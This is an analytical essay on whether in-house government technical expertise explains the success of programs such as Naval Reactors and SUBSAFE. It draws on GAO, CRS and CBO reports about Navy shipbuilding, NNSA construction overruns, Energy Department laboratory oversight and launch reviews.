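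The department's acquisition workforce grew from about 126,000 people in 2008 to about 153,000 in 2015, well above its target. But the department missed its targets for engineering and contracting, two of the fields it had called priorities. New employees also needed years to gain experience, and the total includes many people who do not judge designs. Rickover had warned in 1970 that technical capability takes many years to build and only a short time to lose.

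### When the government leads and the program still fails

The Coast Guard's record has been mixed since the government took charge of its programs, which suggests that integrators may not have been the main problem. GAO's *Coast Guard Acquisitions* found that construction of the Offshore Patrol Cutter began before one critical technology was mature. Parts of the ship then needed redesigning, which contributed to a delay of almost four years in the first delivery. Homeland Security canceled two of the cutters in July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coast Guard Cutter Procurement*, no Offshore Patrol Cutter had entered service by January 2026.

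The Coast Guard had an easier time with a smaller ship, the Fast Response Cutter. It shelved the integrator's design and turned to a commercially available one. The plan had called for 58 cutters, and the Coast Guard later raised the number. The ship's smaller size must explain some of the difference, but starting from a tested design probably helped too.

The Navy hoped for the same advantage when it ordered the Constellation frigate in 2020. It chose a design based on a frigate already in service with the French and Italian navies and hired a Wisconsin shipyard owned by the Italian company Fincantieri to build it. The Navy then required so many changes to meet its own standards that little of the original design remained. The yard began construction in August 2022, before the design was complete. By 2024 the first ship was about three years behind schedule, and the design was well over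 a tenth heavier than first estimated. In November 2025 the Navy canceled four of the six frigates it had ordered and kept the two already under construction.

The Navy's engineers had plenty of power over the frigate's design, and Fincantieri was not a lead systems integrator. The frigate therefore supports the 1972 procurement commission's complaint that government designers can make a system too elaborate. It also supports criticism of the Navy's decision after the Cold War to cut its own ship-design staff sharply and leave more of the work to industry. A larger group of experienced designers might have seen before the contract that the European ship needed extensive changes, and advised the Navy either to relax its standards or to start with a new design.

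Unstable budgets can also damage a program whose buyer has strong engineers. One company in the nuclear shipbuilding program grew from 12,000 workers in 1971 to 26,000 in 1977. It offered bonuses and chartered up to 50 buses a day to bring people from many miles away. Navy officials told GAO that the share of skilled workers fell from 85% to 50%, and that productivity fell with it. Officials at Electric Boat, one of the two nuclear yards, also blamed the government for ordering ships too early and for using fixed-price contracts before designs were finished. Rickover's engineers supervised the reactors throughout this period, but they could not provide a steady shipbuilding plan or enough experienced welders.

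Some of these causes overlap with the shortage of expertise. A capable buyer should be able to recognize an immature technology before construction begins and estimate how much a new requirement will delay the ship. But it may not have the authority to wait, as Future Combat Systems showed. These programs are stronger evidence for keeping technical staff than for the claim that the lack of them was the main reason for failure.

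The department has since begun to cut staff again. In February 2025 it announced that it would reduce its civilian workforce by 5% to 8%. That target covered every kind of civilian job, so it does not show how many engineers would leave.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cut from 94 to 46 at the office that oversees realistic tests of major weapons before full production. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. But the office does not answer to program managers, who have a reason to accept a favorable reading of an ambiguous test when they want to keep a weapon on schedule. That independence is useful even if Rickover might have called its staff checkers too. With half as many people, the office will have to examine fewer tests or rely more on what the programs and their contractors report.

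## The Energy Department and its laboratory contractors

The Energy Department owns the laboratories that design naval reactors, as well as the laboratories and factories that design and build nuclear warheads. Management and operating contractors, which are companies or universities hired to run government-owned sites, operate both groups. Since 2000 the department's half of Naval Reactors has belonged to the same agency as the weapons sites, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Yet people cite Naval Reactors as a model for managing contractors and much of the rest of the department as a warning.

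In 1990 GAO put the department's contract management on its list of high-risk federal activities because the department had a record of poor oversight. In 2009 GAO removed the Office of Science, which oversees most of the civilian research laboratories, from the list after the office improved. That left NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up old weapons sites. In 2013, according to GAO's *DOE's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*, it also removed construction projects that cost less than $750 million. In 2026 GAO still classed the department's project management as high risk, along with the expected cost of the cleanup.

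### The Uranium Processing Facility

NNSA's largest overrun is at Y-12, a weapons site in Tennessee. The new Uranium Processing Facility there will process uranium for warheads and for the Navy's reactor fuel, so Naval Reactors depends on a building it does not manage. When planning began in 2004, NNSA thought the facility might cost $1.1 billion. According to GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), the department approved a budget of $6.5 billion in March 2018 and expected full operation by 2026. In December 2024 it raised the budget to $10.35 billion and moved full operation to 2034.

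These increases came after NNSA had made the project smaller. In June 2012 it postponed much of the original plan because the Army Corps of Engineers had challenged its cost estimate. Two months later NNSA found the equipment would not fit inside the building, and it expected to pay another $540 million to raise the roof. NNSA blamed the contractor for mismanaging its subcontractors' work.

For the later increases, NNSA and the department's project management office blamed the contractor's performance, the pandemic, a shortage of workers and the contractor's late warning about costs. They also faulted federal managers at Y-12 for letting the contractor neglect the system that was supposed to reveal overruns early. If a task budgeted at $100 million costs $120 million, the monthly report should show a $20 million overrun, but the overrun disappears if the contractor moves $20 million from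 its reserve into the task's budget. By April 2021 the contractor had spent $367 million of a $412 million reserve that was meant to last until late 2025.

An official trained in cost accounting could have caught the misuse of the reserve. The government needed an engineer who could compare the subcontractors' drawings and see in time that the equipment would not fit. ENR, a construction magazine, quoted a critic who doubted that NNSA had the expertise to work out what its largest projects would involve. But better engineers could not have prevented the pandemic or supplied the missing workers.

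According to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), overruns on NNSA's major projects grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025. The uranium facility accounted for about 80% of the total, but seven other projects had also exceeded their original budgets by more than 20% or were expected to.

### Too few people who understood the work

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 as an independent agency to advise the department on safety at its weapons sites. In *Recommendation 93-3*, the board's chairman, Conway (1993), told Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary that technical expertise at these sites was declining. The board had said for three years in a row that the most important safety problem there was the difficulty of attracting and keeping qualified staff.

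Conway supported this with a decade of earlier reviews. In 1981 the department's safety reviewers reported a shortage of competent people at headquarters. In 1987 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, studied the reactors that made material for warheads. It found that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety concerns, partly because the contractors knew much more than the department's own staff. In 1991 the energy secretary wrote to the president that many of the department's managers and employees lacked the technical knowledge to do their jobs.

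This evidence is mostly expert judgment. Conway did not count the department's engineers or show that sites with fewer of them had more accidents. Some of the critics had also learned their standards at Naval Reactors. James Watkins, the secretary who wrote the 1991 letter, was a retired admiral who had worked for Rickover. But a secretary has little reason to tell the president that the department's staff are unqualified unless he believes it, and the National Research Council independently reached a similar view.

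The board asked the department to make technical recruitment an agency-wide goal. It wanted the department to have permission to hire for key posts outside the normal civil service rules, and it suggested taking on nuclear-trained officers whom the armed forces no longer needed. It also wanted promising junior staff to move between headquarters and the field, as people at Naval Reactors do.

Three years later, *The DOE Technical Personnel Problem* (Crawford 1996), a study for the board, still found a serious shortage of qualified people. John Crawford had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters from 1952 to 1963. The board closed the recommendation in November 1999, according to the Department of Energy's chronology, *Recommendation 93-3, Improving DOE Technical Capability in Defense Nuclear Facilities*. The closure means the board accepted what the department had done, though the shortage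 may have continued.

### Too many people checking it

O'Leary soon received nearly the opposite complaint. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, reported to her on the future of the department's ten largest laboratories. After visiting laboratories and talking to the people who worked there, its members concluded that Congress and the department were smothering the laboratories with detailed instructions and audits. They wanted the government to decide what research it needed and let the laboratories decide how to do it. They proposed moving the laboratories out of the department's direct control and into nonprofit corporations.

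Congress ordered another study after three protesters broke into Y-12 in 2012. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral and nuclear submariner, led a 12-member panel that visited most of the main nuclear weapons facilities, heard many witnesses and reported unanimously in 2014. According to the National Academies, which later studied the reforms, the panel found that poor relations between the government and its contractors had encouraged "burdensome transactional oversight", which means supervising individual tasks and procedures instead of judging results. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (2015) listed similar concerns, including a management style that encouraged excessive control and too little attention to results.

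A commission that visited all 17 of the department's laboratories and heard 85 witnesses reported on them in 2015. Its co-chairman, Jared Cohon, described its work at a February 2016 hearing, printed as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE for the 21st Century* (2017). He said trust between the laboratories and the department had broken down and both sides were responsible. But the laboratories under the Office of Science generally got on much better with the department than the others did.

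Three investigations over twenty years are hard to dismiss, but much of their evidence came from people who ran or worked in the laboratories and probably disliked being audited. Mies's panel also inherited about 50 earlier studies, and Cohon's commission reviewed more than 50, so all these reports may agree partly because the later groups had read the earlier reports.

### How both complaints can be true

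The critics were partly looking at different kinds of work. Conway was most concerned with dangerous work such as processing plutonium, while Galvin wrote about laboratories that also did much ordinary science. The department might have supervised physicists too closely and a plutonium plant too loosely at the same time, though both complaints could also be true of a single site.

Suppose a laboratory wants to change how it packs radioactive waste, and six federal offices must approve the new procedure. Each office sends back 20% of the proposals it receives for faults in the paperwork. A safe proposal has a 0.8⁶ chance, or about 26%, of passing all six at the first attempt. If nobody in the six offices understands the chemistry, a dangerous proposal has the same chance. The laboratory's complaint of too much oversight and a safety board's complaint that the overseers don't know enough can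 both be fair. Adding a seventh office of the same kind would cause more delay without making either proposal safer.

An accident in 2014 shows how this can happen. At Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, a revised procedure called for adding an organic absorbent to drums of waste that contained nitrate salts, and workers used a cat litter made from wheat. Nitrates can react with organic material, and that February a drum burst in the department's underground repository in New Mexico. Tim Murphy, who chaired the 2016 hearing, put the cost at $500 million. An inspector who only checked whether the workers followed the written procedure would probably have approved the litter. The laboratory and the department needed somebody who knew enough chemistry to object to the procedure itself.

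Augustine drew a different lesson from the accident. He told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the department's investigation had found confused responsibilities and lapses in leadership, much as his panel had found across the weapons program. The two explanations are complementary, because a chemist who notices the danger also needs to know who can stop the work.

In 1999 Congress passed a law to set up NNSA as a partly independent agency within the department, hoping to give the weapons program a clear mission. But the energy secretary still had to certify the safety of the weapons personally every year, so he could not leave the program to others. Mies's panel found two headquarters staffs with overlapping duties. An advisory committee on nuclear safety had warned against such layers in a 1989 letter that Conway quoted. It wanted knowledgeable people in charge of operations,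 with the authority to act, and did not want staff to have to work through "buffers of people who are not technically competent."

Mies described many pockets of technically competent people in a dysfunctional culture, which suggests that by 2014 the shortage of expertise was uneven. It is hard to blame the contracts alone, because the Office of Science has succeeded while also using management and operating contractors. Its work is usually less dangerous, though, so its staff can leave more decisions to the laboratories.

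The cleanup program shows how much a technical choice can cost. The Hanford site in Washington State holds millions of gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. The department plans to turn much of it into glass, but some of the less radioactive part, called low-activity waste, could instead go into grout, a material like cement. GAO estimated that grouting the remaining low-activity waste could save up to $210 billion. To find that saving, officials would need to understand the alternatives to glass, not just check whether a contractor is making the glass correctly. Even then, state regulators and past legal agreements limit what the department can choose.

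### What the reformers took from Naval Reactors

Augustine called Naval Reactors enormously successful and most of the rest of NNSA highly inefficient. His panel wanted Congress to fold NNSA back into the Energy Department as an Office of Nuclear Security. The energy secretary would set policy, and the office's director would have the power to carry it out. In August 2014 Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, reported that the panel would probably propose a fixed term for NNSA's head, like the one for the director of Naval Reactors. Mies said the panel based its management advice on the practices of high-performing organizations, above all capable leaders with clear responsibilities.

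The panel thus mostly borrowed ideas about authority and continuity from Naval Reactors. Those may be easier to write into a law than technical skill, but they do little good if the director and his staff can't follow a technical argument. Augustine did want an energy secretary with a scientific background, and the panel asked for better cost estimators and program managers.

In September 2003 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board sought advice from Naval Reactors, questioning two senior officials there, Thomas Beckett and Storm Kauffman, about how they oversaw contractors. Kauffman said headquarters had to approve just about every detail of design and procedure. That is more control than most of the Energy Department's critics would tolerate, so the amount of oversight can't be the whole problem.

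A board staff member asked why so many approvals did not create a huge bottleneck. Kauffman replied that his engineers dealt with urgent problems in the fleet first. Beckett added that the office usually refused to consider waivers, so it received far fewer letters, and that it preferred to change a requirement that was too narrow. The office also used no professional auditors. Kauffman said that without staff as expert as the contractors', the government could not hold a useful technical conversation with them.

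Board members also asked about money, and Beckett described the laboratories' fixed fees. Mies later criticized NNSA's fee structure. In comments that Exchange Monitor published in 2014, he said it invited detailed, compliance-based oversight. If a contractor earns part of its fee by completing a list of tasks, someone in government has to decide whether it has completed each one.

The board also asked whether anyone pressed Naval Reactors to accept less safety. Beckett said its first prototype reactor had so many automatic safety interlocks that it kept shutting down, until Rickover disabled some of them. Someone checking the reactor against a list of required interlocks could not have made that decision safely, because it required knowing which ones the reactor could do without.

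The board's questions were friendly. Former Naval Reactors people had served on the board and its staff, and its vice chairman had worked for the program as a contractor for 12 years. But Beckett warned that the lessons might not transfer to organizations with different missions, cultures, leaders or experience. He also said that only about half of the 380 people at headquarters were engineers, far fewer than the 300 in NASA's account of the same year.

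The department has since relied more on contractors' own systems for finding and correcting their mistakes. This resembles what NASA called insight. In 2026 GAO advised the cleanup office to define what makes such a system effective and to set measurable criteria for judging it. Naval Reactors inspects both the work and the contractor's assessment of it.

### Independent advice and a smaller staff

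The weapons laboratories have a good argument against the department directing them as closely as Naval Reactors directs Bettis and Knolls. Because the United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992, the directors of the three laboratories must rely on experiments and calculations when they tell the government each year whether the warheads remain safe and reliable. Their opinion would be worth much less if an official trying to keep a weapon on schedule could tell them what to conclude. The laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers, which the government supports to provide long-term research and advice, subject to limits on conflicts of interest. Cohon's commission wanted the department to treat them as trusted partners again.

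This is a strong argument against dictating a laboratory's conclusions but a weaker one against questioning them. Kauffman told the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that technical requirements at Naval Reactors usually begin in discussions between headquarters and the contractors. The contractors then write a formal recommendation, and headquarters often returns it with technical comments for them to resolve. The laboratories also have their own interests. A laboratory that advises the government to build a new research facility may expect to run it, so an official needs some technical knowledge to tell whether the facility would also serve the country's needs.

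NNSA has few officials to do this. At the start of 2025 it had roughly 2,000 federal employees and about 60,000 contractor employees, a ratio of one to 30. At Naval Reactors' laboratories, the ratio was about one to nine in 2003. GAO wrote in February 2025 that NNSA was busier than at any time since the Cold War, with a $200 billion program to modernize the country's nuclear forces.

That same month the Trump administration fired a group of NNSA employees. Press reports put the number at 300 or more, while the department said it was fewer than 50. The department withdrew most of the dismissals within days. More than 100 other employees accepted offers to resign. During the government shutdown that October, NNSA sent about 1,400 people home and kept fewer than 400 at work, which suggests a total staff of about 1,800.

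An agency can cut its staff without weakening it if it removes duplicate reviewers and keeps its best engineers. The February firings instead removed probationary employees, many of them recent recruits, regardless of their skills. In 1993 the safety board had urged the department to strengthen its technical staff by replacing people who left with better-qualified ones.

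## Whether Naval Reactors proves that in-house expertise works

People who hold up Naval Reactors as a model credit the engineers at its headquarters for its success. They claim that an office with the same mission, money and suppliers, but without those engineers, would have done worse. Nobody has run such an office, and Naval Reactors has several other advantages that most agencies lack.

People also cite Naval Reactors because it succeeded. If fifty agencies had kept strong technical staffs and only one had done well, admirers of in-house expertise could still point to that one.

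### What the safety record can show

The program has run its reactors for roughly 7,700 reactor-years without a reactor accident. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate is below 3/*n*, with about 95% confidence. Here that means fewer than one accident in about 2,600 reactor-years. With 96 reactors running, the record is consistent with a rate as high as one accident every 27 years.

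American commercial nuclear plants have had one famous accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, naval reactors would be expected to have had about 1.5 accidents by now, with a 20% chance of none. The comparison is rough, because naval reactors are smaller and a single accident is a poor basis for a rate. But the clean record alone is not strong evidence that Naval Reactors does better than a civilian industry whose regulator reviews designs without directing them.

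Small faults are more informative than accidents because they happen often enough to study. GAO found that the incidents it sampled were mostly blown fuses and loose wires, which is better evidence of good engineering than the absence of a disaster.

### Other things that could explain it

Naval Reactors has one mission, and nearly all its reactors are pressurized-water reactors, which keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Engineers can therefore apply what they learn on one ship to the next. Acquisition Talk's *Why aren't more acquisition offices run like Naval Reactors?* adds that propulsion is fairly self-contained and that the office has to coordinate with only three classes of ship now in development or production. It also argues that an equally closed office running communications networks would struggle, because networks have to work with everyone else's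 equipment.

A narrow mission makes expertise easier to build, but it did not keep Soviet submarines safe. The Soviet Union also built mostly pressurized-water reactors for a single navy, in secret, with captive factories and high priority. In July 1961 a coolant leak aboard the submarine *K-19* exposed the crew to radiation that killed eight men within weeks. In August 1985 a reactor on *K-431* exploded during refueling near Vladivostok and killed ten. So a single mission, a sole buyer and secrecy are not enough to make naval reactors safe. But the comparison doesn't prove that expertise explains the difference, because the Soviet Union had excellent reactor designers and may instead have lacked a customer who could refuse a badly built ship.

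The Navy's position as sole buyer probably helps Naval Reactors get what it wants from contractors. A factory that depends on the Navy will accept hand-picked inspectors whom a company with other customers might refuse. But the Energy Department is also the only customer for warheads, and it has struggled to control the contractors who make them. The Navy can also depend on a single supplier. According to the Congressional Budget Office (2003), only one American shipyard, Newport News, can refuel a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. The contract to refuel the *Carl Vinson* was worth $1.52 billion, including a fee of $144 million. The Navy could not credibly threaten to take that work elsewhere, but it could write detailed specifications, decide whether to waive them and station Naval Reactors staff at the yard, all of which require people who know the work.

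Funding has been less steady than the program's reputation suggests. In a talk published by the Naval Submarine League (2015), Ronald O'Rourke, a naval analyst at the Congressional Research Service, said that an $11 million shortfall in fiscal 2014 had threatened to delay the design of a new submarine's reactor core by six months. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) shows the same $1.946 billion for Naval Reactors in 2024 and 2025, which was a cut after inflation. The department requested $2.346 billion for 2026, and Congress provided about 9% less. Steady funding could not have produced the safety record without people who can find a bad weld, but it does keep those people, since specialists leave if their project stops every few years.

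Support in Congress has protected the experts more directly. Navy promotion boards passed over Rickover twice in the early 1950s, which would have forced him to retire if senators had not pressed the Navy to promote him in 1953. Congress later wrote the director's long term into law. But this support also results partly from the program's success, because few senators would defend an office whose reactors kept failing.

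The founder's influence is the easiest of these explanations to test, because Rickover left in January 1982. Even if the program had run only today's 96 reactors for the 44 years since then, it would have accumulated more than 4,200 reactor-years, over half its total. The record therefore did not depend on his presence. It may have depended on the people he chose and the habits he taught them, but there is no similar program that began without him to compare it with.

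Secrecy could make Naval Reactors' safety record look better without making the reactors safer. A large release of radiation would be hard to hide from shipyard workers, foreign ports and state governments, but a near miss in the middle of the Pacific would be much easier to conceal.

### What outsiders cannot check

The incident reports that GAO sampled came from prototypes on land, not ships. The public cannot count emergency shutdowns at sea or compare them over time. It also cannot compare the cost of a naval reactor with a market price, because nobody else sells one. Acquisition Talk praises the office but complains that it is hard to get any data from it.

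The most useful missing number is the share of bad proposals that Naval Reactors headquarters catches. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is closer to 30% or 90%. An auditor with the right clearance could find out by giving reviewers old designs with known faults and counting how many they spot. The office may have run such tests, but it does not appear to have published any.

### The spent-fuel facility in Idaho

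Governments want their contractors to control costs and meet schedules as well as work safely. The best public evidence on Naval Reactors' costs and schedules comes from a building project at the Idaho National Laboratory. The office will use the building to unload used reactor fuel, process it and package it for storage. The existing facility is more than 65 years old and cannot unload the long containers that now carry fuel from aircraft carriers.

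GAO's December 2024 audit, *Naval Reactors*, lists the estimates through 2022. The last row comes from GAO's February 2026 review of major projects.

| Date of estimate | Cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | $1.69 billion | June 2025 |
| October 2019 | $2.06 billion | June 2026 |
| July 2021 | $2.33 billion | June 2026 |
| October 2022 | $3.00 billion | September 2028 |
| June 2025 | $4.53 billion | September 2031 |

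The cost of the Naval Reactors construction project has risen by 169%, and its completion has slipped by more than six years. The budget for NNSA's Uranium Processing Facility rose by 59% over about the same period, though NNSA had already cut that project back before 2018. Even so, these figures are no evidence that Naval Reactors is better than the rest of the Department of Energy at constructing buildings.

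Fluor Marine Propulsion, the company that has run Naval Reactors' laboratories since 2018, managed the project. It blamed a shortage of construction workers, the pandemic, unexpected ground conditions and a subcontractor that did not fully understand the quality requirements for the concrete foundation. The foundation cracked, and work stopped for about four months from February 2022. Fluor had already reported in April 2020 that its construction subcontractor was slow to fix quality problems. In September 2023 it reported a similar problem, and some corrections to the subcontractors' procedures were one or two years overdue.

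GAO objected that Naval Reactors had relied on Fluor to explain the overruns on a project that Fluor was managing. Project managers had signed every assessment of the overruns, and the last independent review of the cost was in 2018. Officials replied that their own intrusive oversight made outside reviews unnecessary. The Energy Department's rules require an independent analysis when a project exceeds its budget. But the autonomy that protects Naval Reactors' engineers from outside managers also means that it is not directly subject to those rules, and its own version left out this requirement.

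Expert judgment may even have made the estimates worse. The 2022 estimate showed a low level of cost risk, which GAO noted often happens when estimators rely on specialists' opinions instead of records of past projects. Experienced reactor engineers may be no better than anyone else at estimating how long construction work will take.

Defenders of the office can reply that the strict standards worked. The project's quality inspectors found the bad concrete, and it was right to stop and repair a foundation that will support highly radioactive fuel. This is a reasonable defense on safety, but the delay means that unprocessed fuel from aircraft carriers is piling up in temporary storage, and officials expect to need until the early 2040s to work through it. They also can't count on getting all the money when they want it. The department requested $526 million for the facility in 2026, and Congress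 provided $424 million.

NNSA accepted all six of GAO's recommendations but said it had already finished the independent reviews of costs and quality. GAO disagreed, because the people who did those reviews still answered to the project's managers.

Naval Reactors' preference for doing things itself may be expensive elsewhere too. ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026) reports on another GAO audit of Naval Reactors, covering the cleanup of retired propulsion facilities. Naval Reactors put its liabilities for this work at $6.5 billion. GAO thought it could save billions of dollars and 15 years by working with the Office of Environmental Management, but GAO has long rated that office's contract management as high risk.

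The record on innovation is better, though narrow. The first core of the submarine *Nautilus* lasted about two years, while the reactor in a Virginia-class submarine can run for the ship's planned life of 33 years. Naval Reactors achieved this by improving one type of reactor, the pressurized-water reactor. It put a sodium-cooled reactor into its second submarine, *Seawolf*, but replaced it with a pressurized-water reactor in the late 1950s. That was probably a sound decision for a warship, but nobody can know what a less cautious office might have built since.

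### Seven Navy successes

O'Rourke instead asked which Navy programs had gone well. In his June 2014 testimony, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Case Studies in DOD Acquisition* (2015), he put naval nuclear propulsion first on a list of seven. He credited its success partly to an in-house staff "fully knowledgeable" in the technology that contractors supply. He also credited the office's clear mission, total responsibility, long-serving director, control over suppliers, and strict procedures and training, but did not try to say how much each factor contributed.

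He gave different reasons for the other six:

- The Virginia-class submarine program completed more of its design before construction than earlier programs had, kept its requirements modest and reused existing technology.
- A sonar program upgraded older submarines cheaply by using commercial computer parts and a design open to new suppliers.
- The Aegis missile defense program developed its weapons in small steps and tested each one.
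- The Mobile Landing Platform, a kind of floating pier, adapted a commercial oil tanker for less than half the estimated cost of a new design.
- A bidding method for destroyers tied each shipyard's profit to its offer, which kept two yards competing when there were few ships to build.
- Contracts covering several years let the Navy buy more ships and aircraft for the same money.

O'Rourke mentioned expert staff as a cause only for Naval Reactors, but the other programs may have had them too. Somebody had to decide whether the Virginia design was complete enough to build, and whether the Navy had learned what it needed from an Aegis test. Adapting the tanker required people who knew which commercial features would hold up in naval service. The Navy later misjudged a similar adaptation, the Constellation frigate. Technical judgment therefore probably mattered in four of the six cases. The bidding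 method and the multiyear contracts depended more on the business skills that Kelman wanted agencies to develop.

None of the six needed an office that could approve nearly every detail of a design. O'Rourke also gave the House Armed Services Committee seven general lessons for shipbuilding, including setting realistic prices, finishing the design before construction, and giving industry stable work. The last was to keep a workforce "that understands what it is buying". He said most of these lessons had been familiar for years and the hard part was following them. He also thought officials should stay in their jobs long enough to answer for their decisions, because the results might take years to appear.

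A list of successes cannot show whether these programs had something that failed programs lacked. The list was also O'Rourke's personal choice, as he admitted. He told the Naval Submarine League that he had worried about naming three programs connected with submarines but had decided to follow his own judgment. Still, he had a good reason for studying successes. Doing well does not always mean doing the opposite of what a failed program did, so an analyst who studies only failures may never find out what works.

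### The submarine that sank with a safe reactor

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the submarine *Thresher*. Rickover's office was responsible for its reactor, and other parts of the Navy were responsible for most of the rest of the ship. The *Thresher* sank during a test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard.

At a House Committee on Science hearing in October 2003, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan described what had gone wrong with the *Thresher*. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found that 14% were below standard. At that rate, the submarine had about 420 bad joints. The yard tested only as many as it could without delaying the ship, and the *Thresher* went to sea.

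Investigators thought that a joint on the *Thresher* had probably failed and sprayed water on electrical equipment, that the reactor had then shut down, and that the crew could not restore power in time to save the ship. The loss does not count as a reactor accident, but it shows that a ship can sink even when its reactor works as designed.

The Navy created the SUBSAFE program later that year. It covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and the systems that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. For each part, the shipyard must keep physical evidence that it meets its requirements, such as a metal certificate or a test result. An engineer's assurance is not enough. The Navy has to certify the submarine before it can dive without restrictions. The program manager needs the technical authority and a separate safety office to agree, so he can't approve an exception on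 his own when the ship is late. If that rule had been in force, the results from the 145 joints should have kept the *Thresher* in port.

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 without full SUBSAFE certification. Part of this improvement would have happened without SUBSAFE. Submarines had become sturdier, and only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War. But at that lower rate of three losses in 18 years, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines in the 63 years since SUBSAFE began. Fewer submarines and better navigation could explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

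The SUBSAFE record is stronger evidence than the record of Naval Reactors because it allows a before-and-after comparison. In 1962 the Navy was already the sole buyer of submarines and had captive shipyards, secrecy and friends in Congress, but the *Thresher* still sank. The main change in 1963 was to the rules about evidence and about who could refuse approval. The Navy needed engineers to write and apply those rules, but it had already employed many engineers before then. SUBSAFE is therefore better evidence for giving experts authority than for hiring more of them.

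The director of Naval Reactors weighs safety against cost and schedule himself, while SUBSAFE divides these responsibilities among different people. Both arrangements have good safety records, so the choice between them may matter less than having someone knowledgeable who can stop the work. NASA had a chance to consider the SUBSAFE version before it lost Columbia. CBO notes that in December 2002, less than two months before the shuttle broke up, an interim report by NASA and the Navy suggested an office, independent of the shuttle program, to verify compliance with safety rules.

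### Experts outside the government

The Aerospace Corporation is a federally funded research and development center that checks rockets for the Air Force. Its engineers follow a launch from early design to countdown, using their own laboratories and analysis, and then tell the Air Force in writing whether the rocket is ready. The company does not build rockets and is not responsible for the launch schedule, so it has little to gain from approving a rocket it has doubts about.

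The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that Aerospace's reviews had reduced engineering errors. It gave a failure rate of 2.9% for the launches Aerospace reviewed, against 14.6% for commercial ones. If the whole difference came from the reviews, they would prevent about four out of five failures.

The reviews probably deserve less credit than that. Commercial companies may have flown more new rockets, which fail more often than established ones. The Air Force could also pay for more testing, because a lost spy satellite can cost far more than the rocket carrying it. An insured commercial customer might reasonably accept more risk for a lower price. A fair test would compare the same rockets, at the same stage of development, with and without the reviews.

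The Air Force's experience also shows that having such experts is not enough. After several launch failures and near failures in the late 1990s, it commissioned a review. According to CBO, the main finding was that the Air Force had exercised too little management and engineering oversight of its launch contracts. Aerospace already existed then, so the Air Force had access to experts but did not always make enough use of them.

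Aerospace still matters for the argument because its engineers are not government employees. Some of the benefits of in-house expertise may come from any group that knows the work, stays with it for decades and does not profit from a favorable answer. The government would still need someone who could understand Aerospace's letter and act on it.

### How many people it takes

If the amount of expertise mattered most, the best-staffed overseers should have the best results. In 2003, the Senate's appropriations chairman asked CBO how the shuttle compared with other complicated work that the government contracted out. The review covered nine other activities and gave staff numbers for a few of them. The ratios in the last column are calculated from those numbers.

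| Activity | Government staff | Contractor staff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force launch rockets | 76 | 3,600 | 1 to 47 |
| Livermore weapons laboratory | About 140 | 5,400 | 1 to 39 |
| Savannah River nuclear site | About 400 | 13,000 | 1 to 33 |
| Shuttle operations contract, 2002 | 1,191 | 12,958 | 1 to 11 |

The shuttle contract had by far the most government staff per contractor employee, and it was in force when Columbia was lost. The Air Force program had the fewest, although this count leaves out Aerospace's engineers. Its first three launches succeeded, but three are too few to prove much. CBO did not audit how well any of these programs performed, and it chose them because they were interesting rather than typical.

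The numbers therefore can't show that small staffs work as well as large ones, but they make it hard to argue that a particular ratio is enough. An agency would learn more by asking what its staff can find and whether anyone has to listen to them.

The same review shows how formal authority can shift to a contractor. The Army and Boeing jointly led the teams running Future Combat Systems. If a team's two leaders could not agree, Boeing's choice stood unless the Army's representative appealed in writing and proposed an alternative. The Army's program manager had the final word, but a representative who lacked the expertise to propose an alternative could not easily bring the dispute to him.

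Contracts can also weaken a company's reason to get things right. Under the Air Force's new launch contracts, a company had completed its service once the rocket began to leave the pad, whether or not the satellite reached orbit. The Air Force relied on the companies' desire for future business rather than a penalty, and it reviewed the companies' own documents rather than requiring special ones. Because a company had so little money at stake if a launch failed, an independent engineer who could object beforehand was especially valuable.

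### Which conditions matter

The table compares these cases with others from NASA, the Defense Department and the Energy Department. The entries are judgments, and some are debatable.

| Case | Experts on the buyer's side | Power to refuse | Narrow mission | Sole buyer | Steady funding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval reactors | Many | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No reactor accident |
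| Idaho spent-fuel facility | Unclear for construction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Cost up 169% |
| Submarines under SUBSAFE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No certified submarine lost |
| Air Force launches | Yes, at a nonprofit | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | 2.9% failure rate |
| Space shuttle, 1996–2003 | Some, declining | Not the engineers | Yes | Yes | No | Columbia lost |
| Nuclear weapons sites | Uneven | Divided | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Overruns and a costly accident |
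| Future Combat Systems | Few | Mostly on paper | No | Yes | Unclear | Canceled |
| Crew Dragon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Regular flights since 2020 |

When a product is dangerous and its defects can stay hidden, the buyer seems to need people who understand the work and have the power to refuse it. All four cases with good safety results had both the knowledge and the power. The shuttle engineers lacked the power, and the Army, which had formal power over Future Combat Systems, didn't know enough to use it. But eight hand-picked cases are limited evidence that both are necessary, and a single safe program without expert overseers would refute that rule. O'Rourke's list also suggests that the rule is weaker for ordinary purchases.

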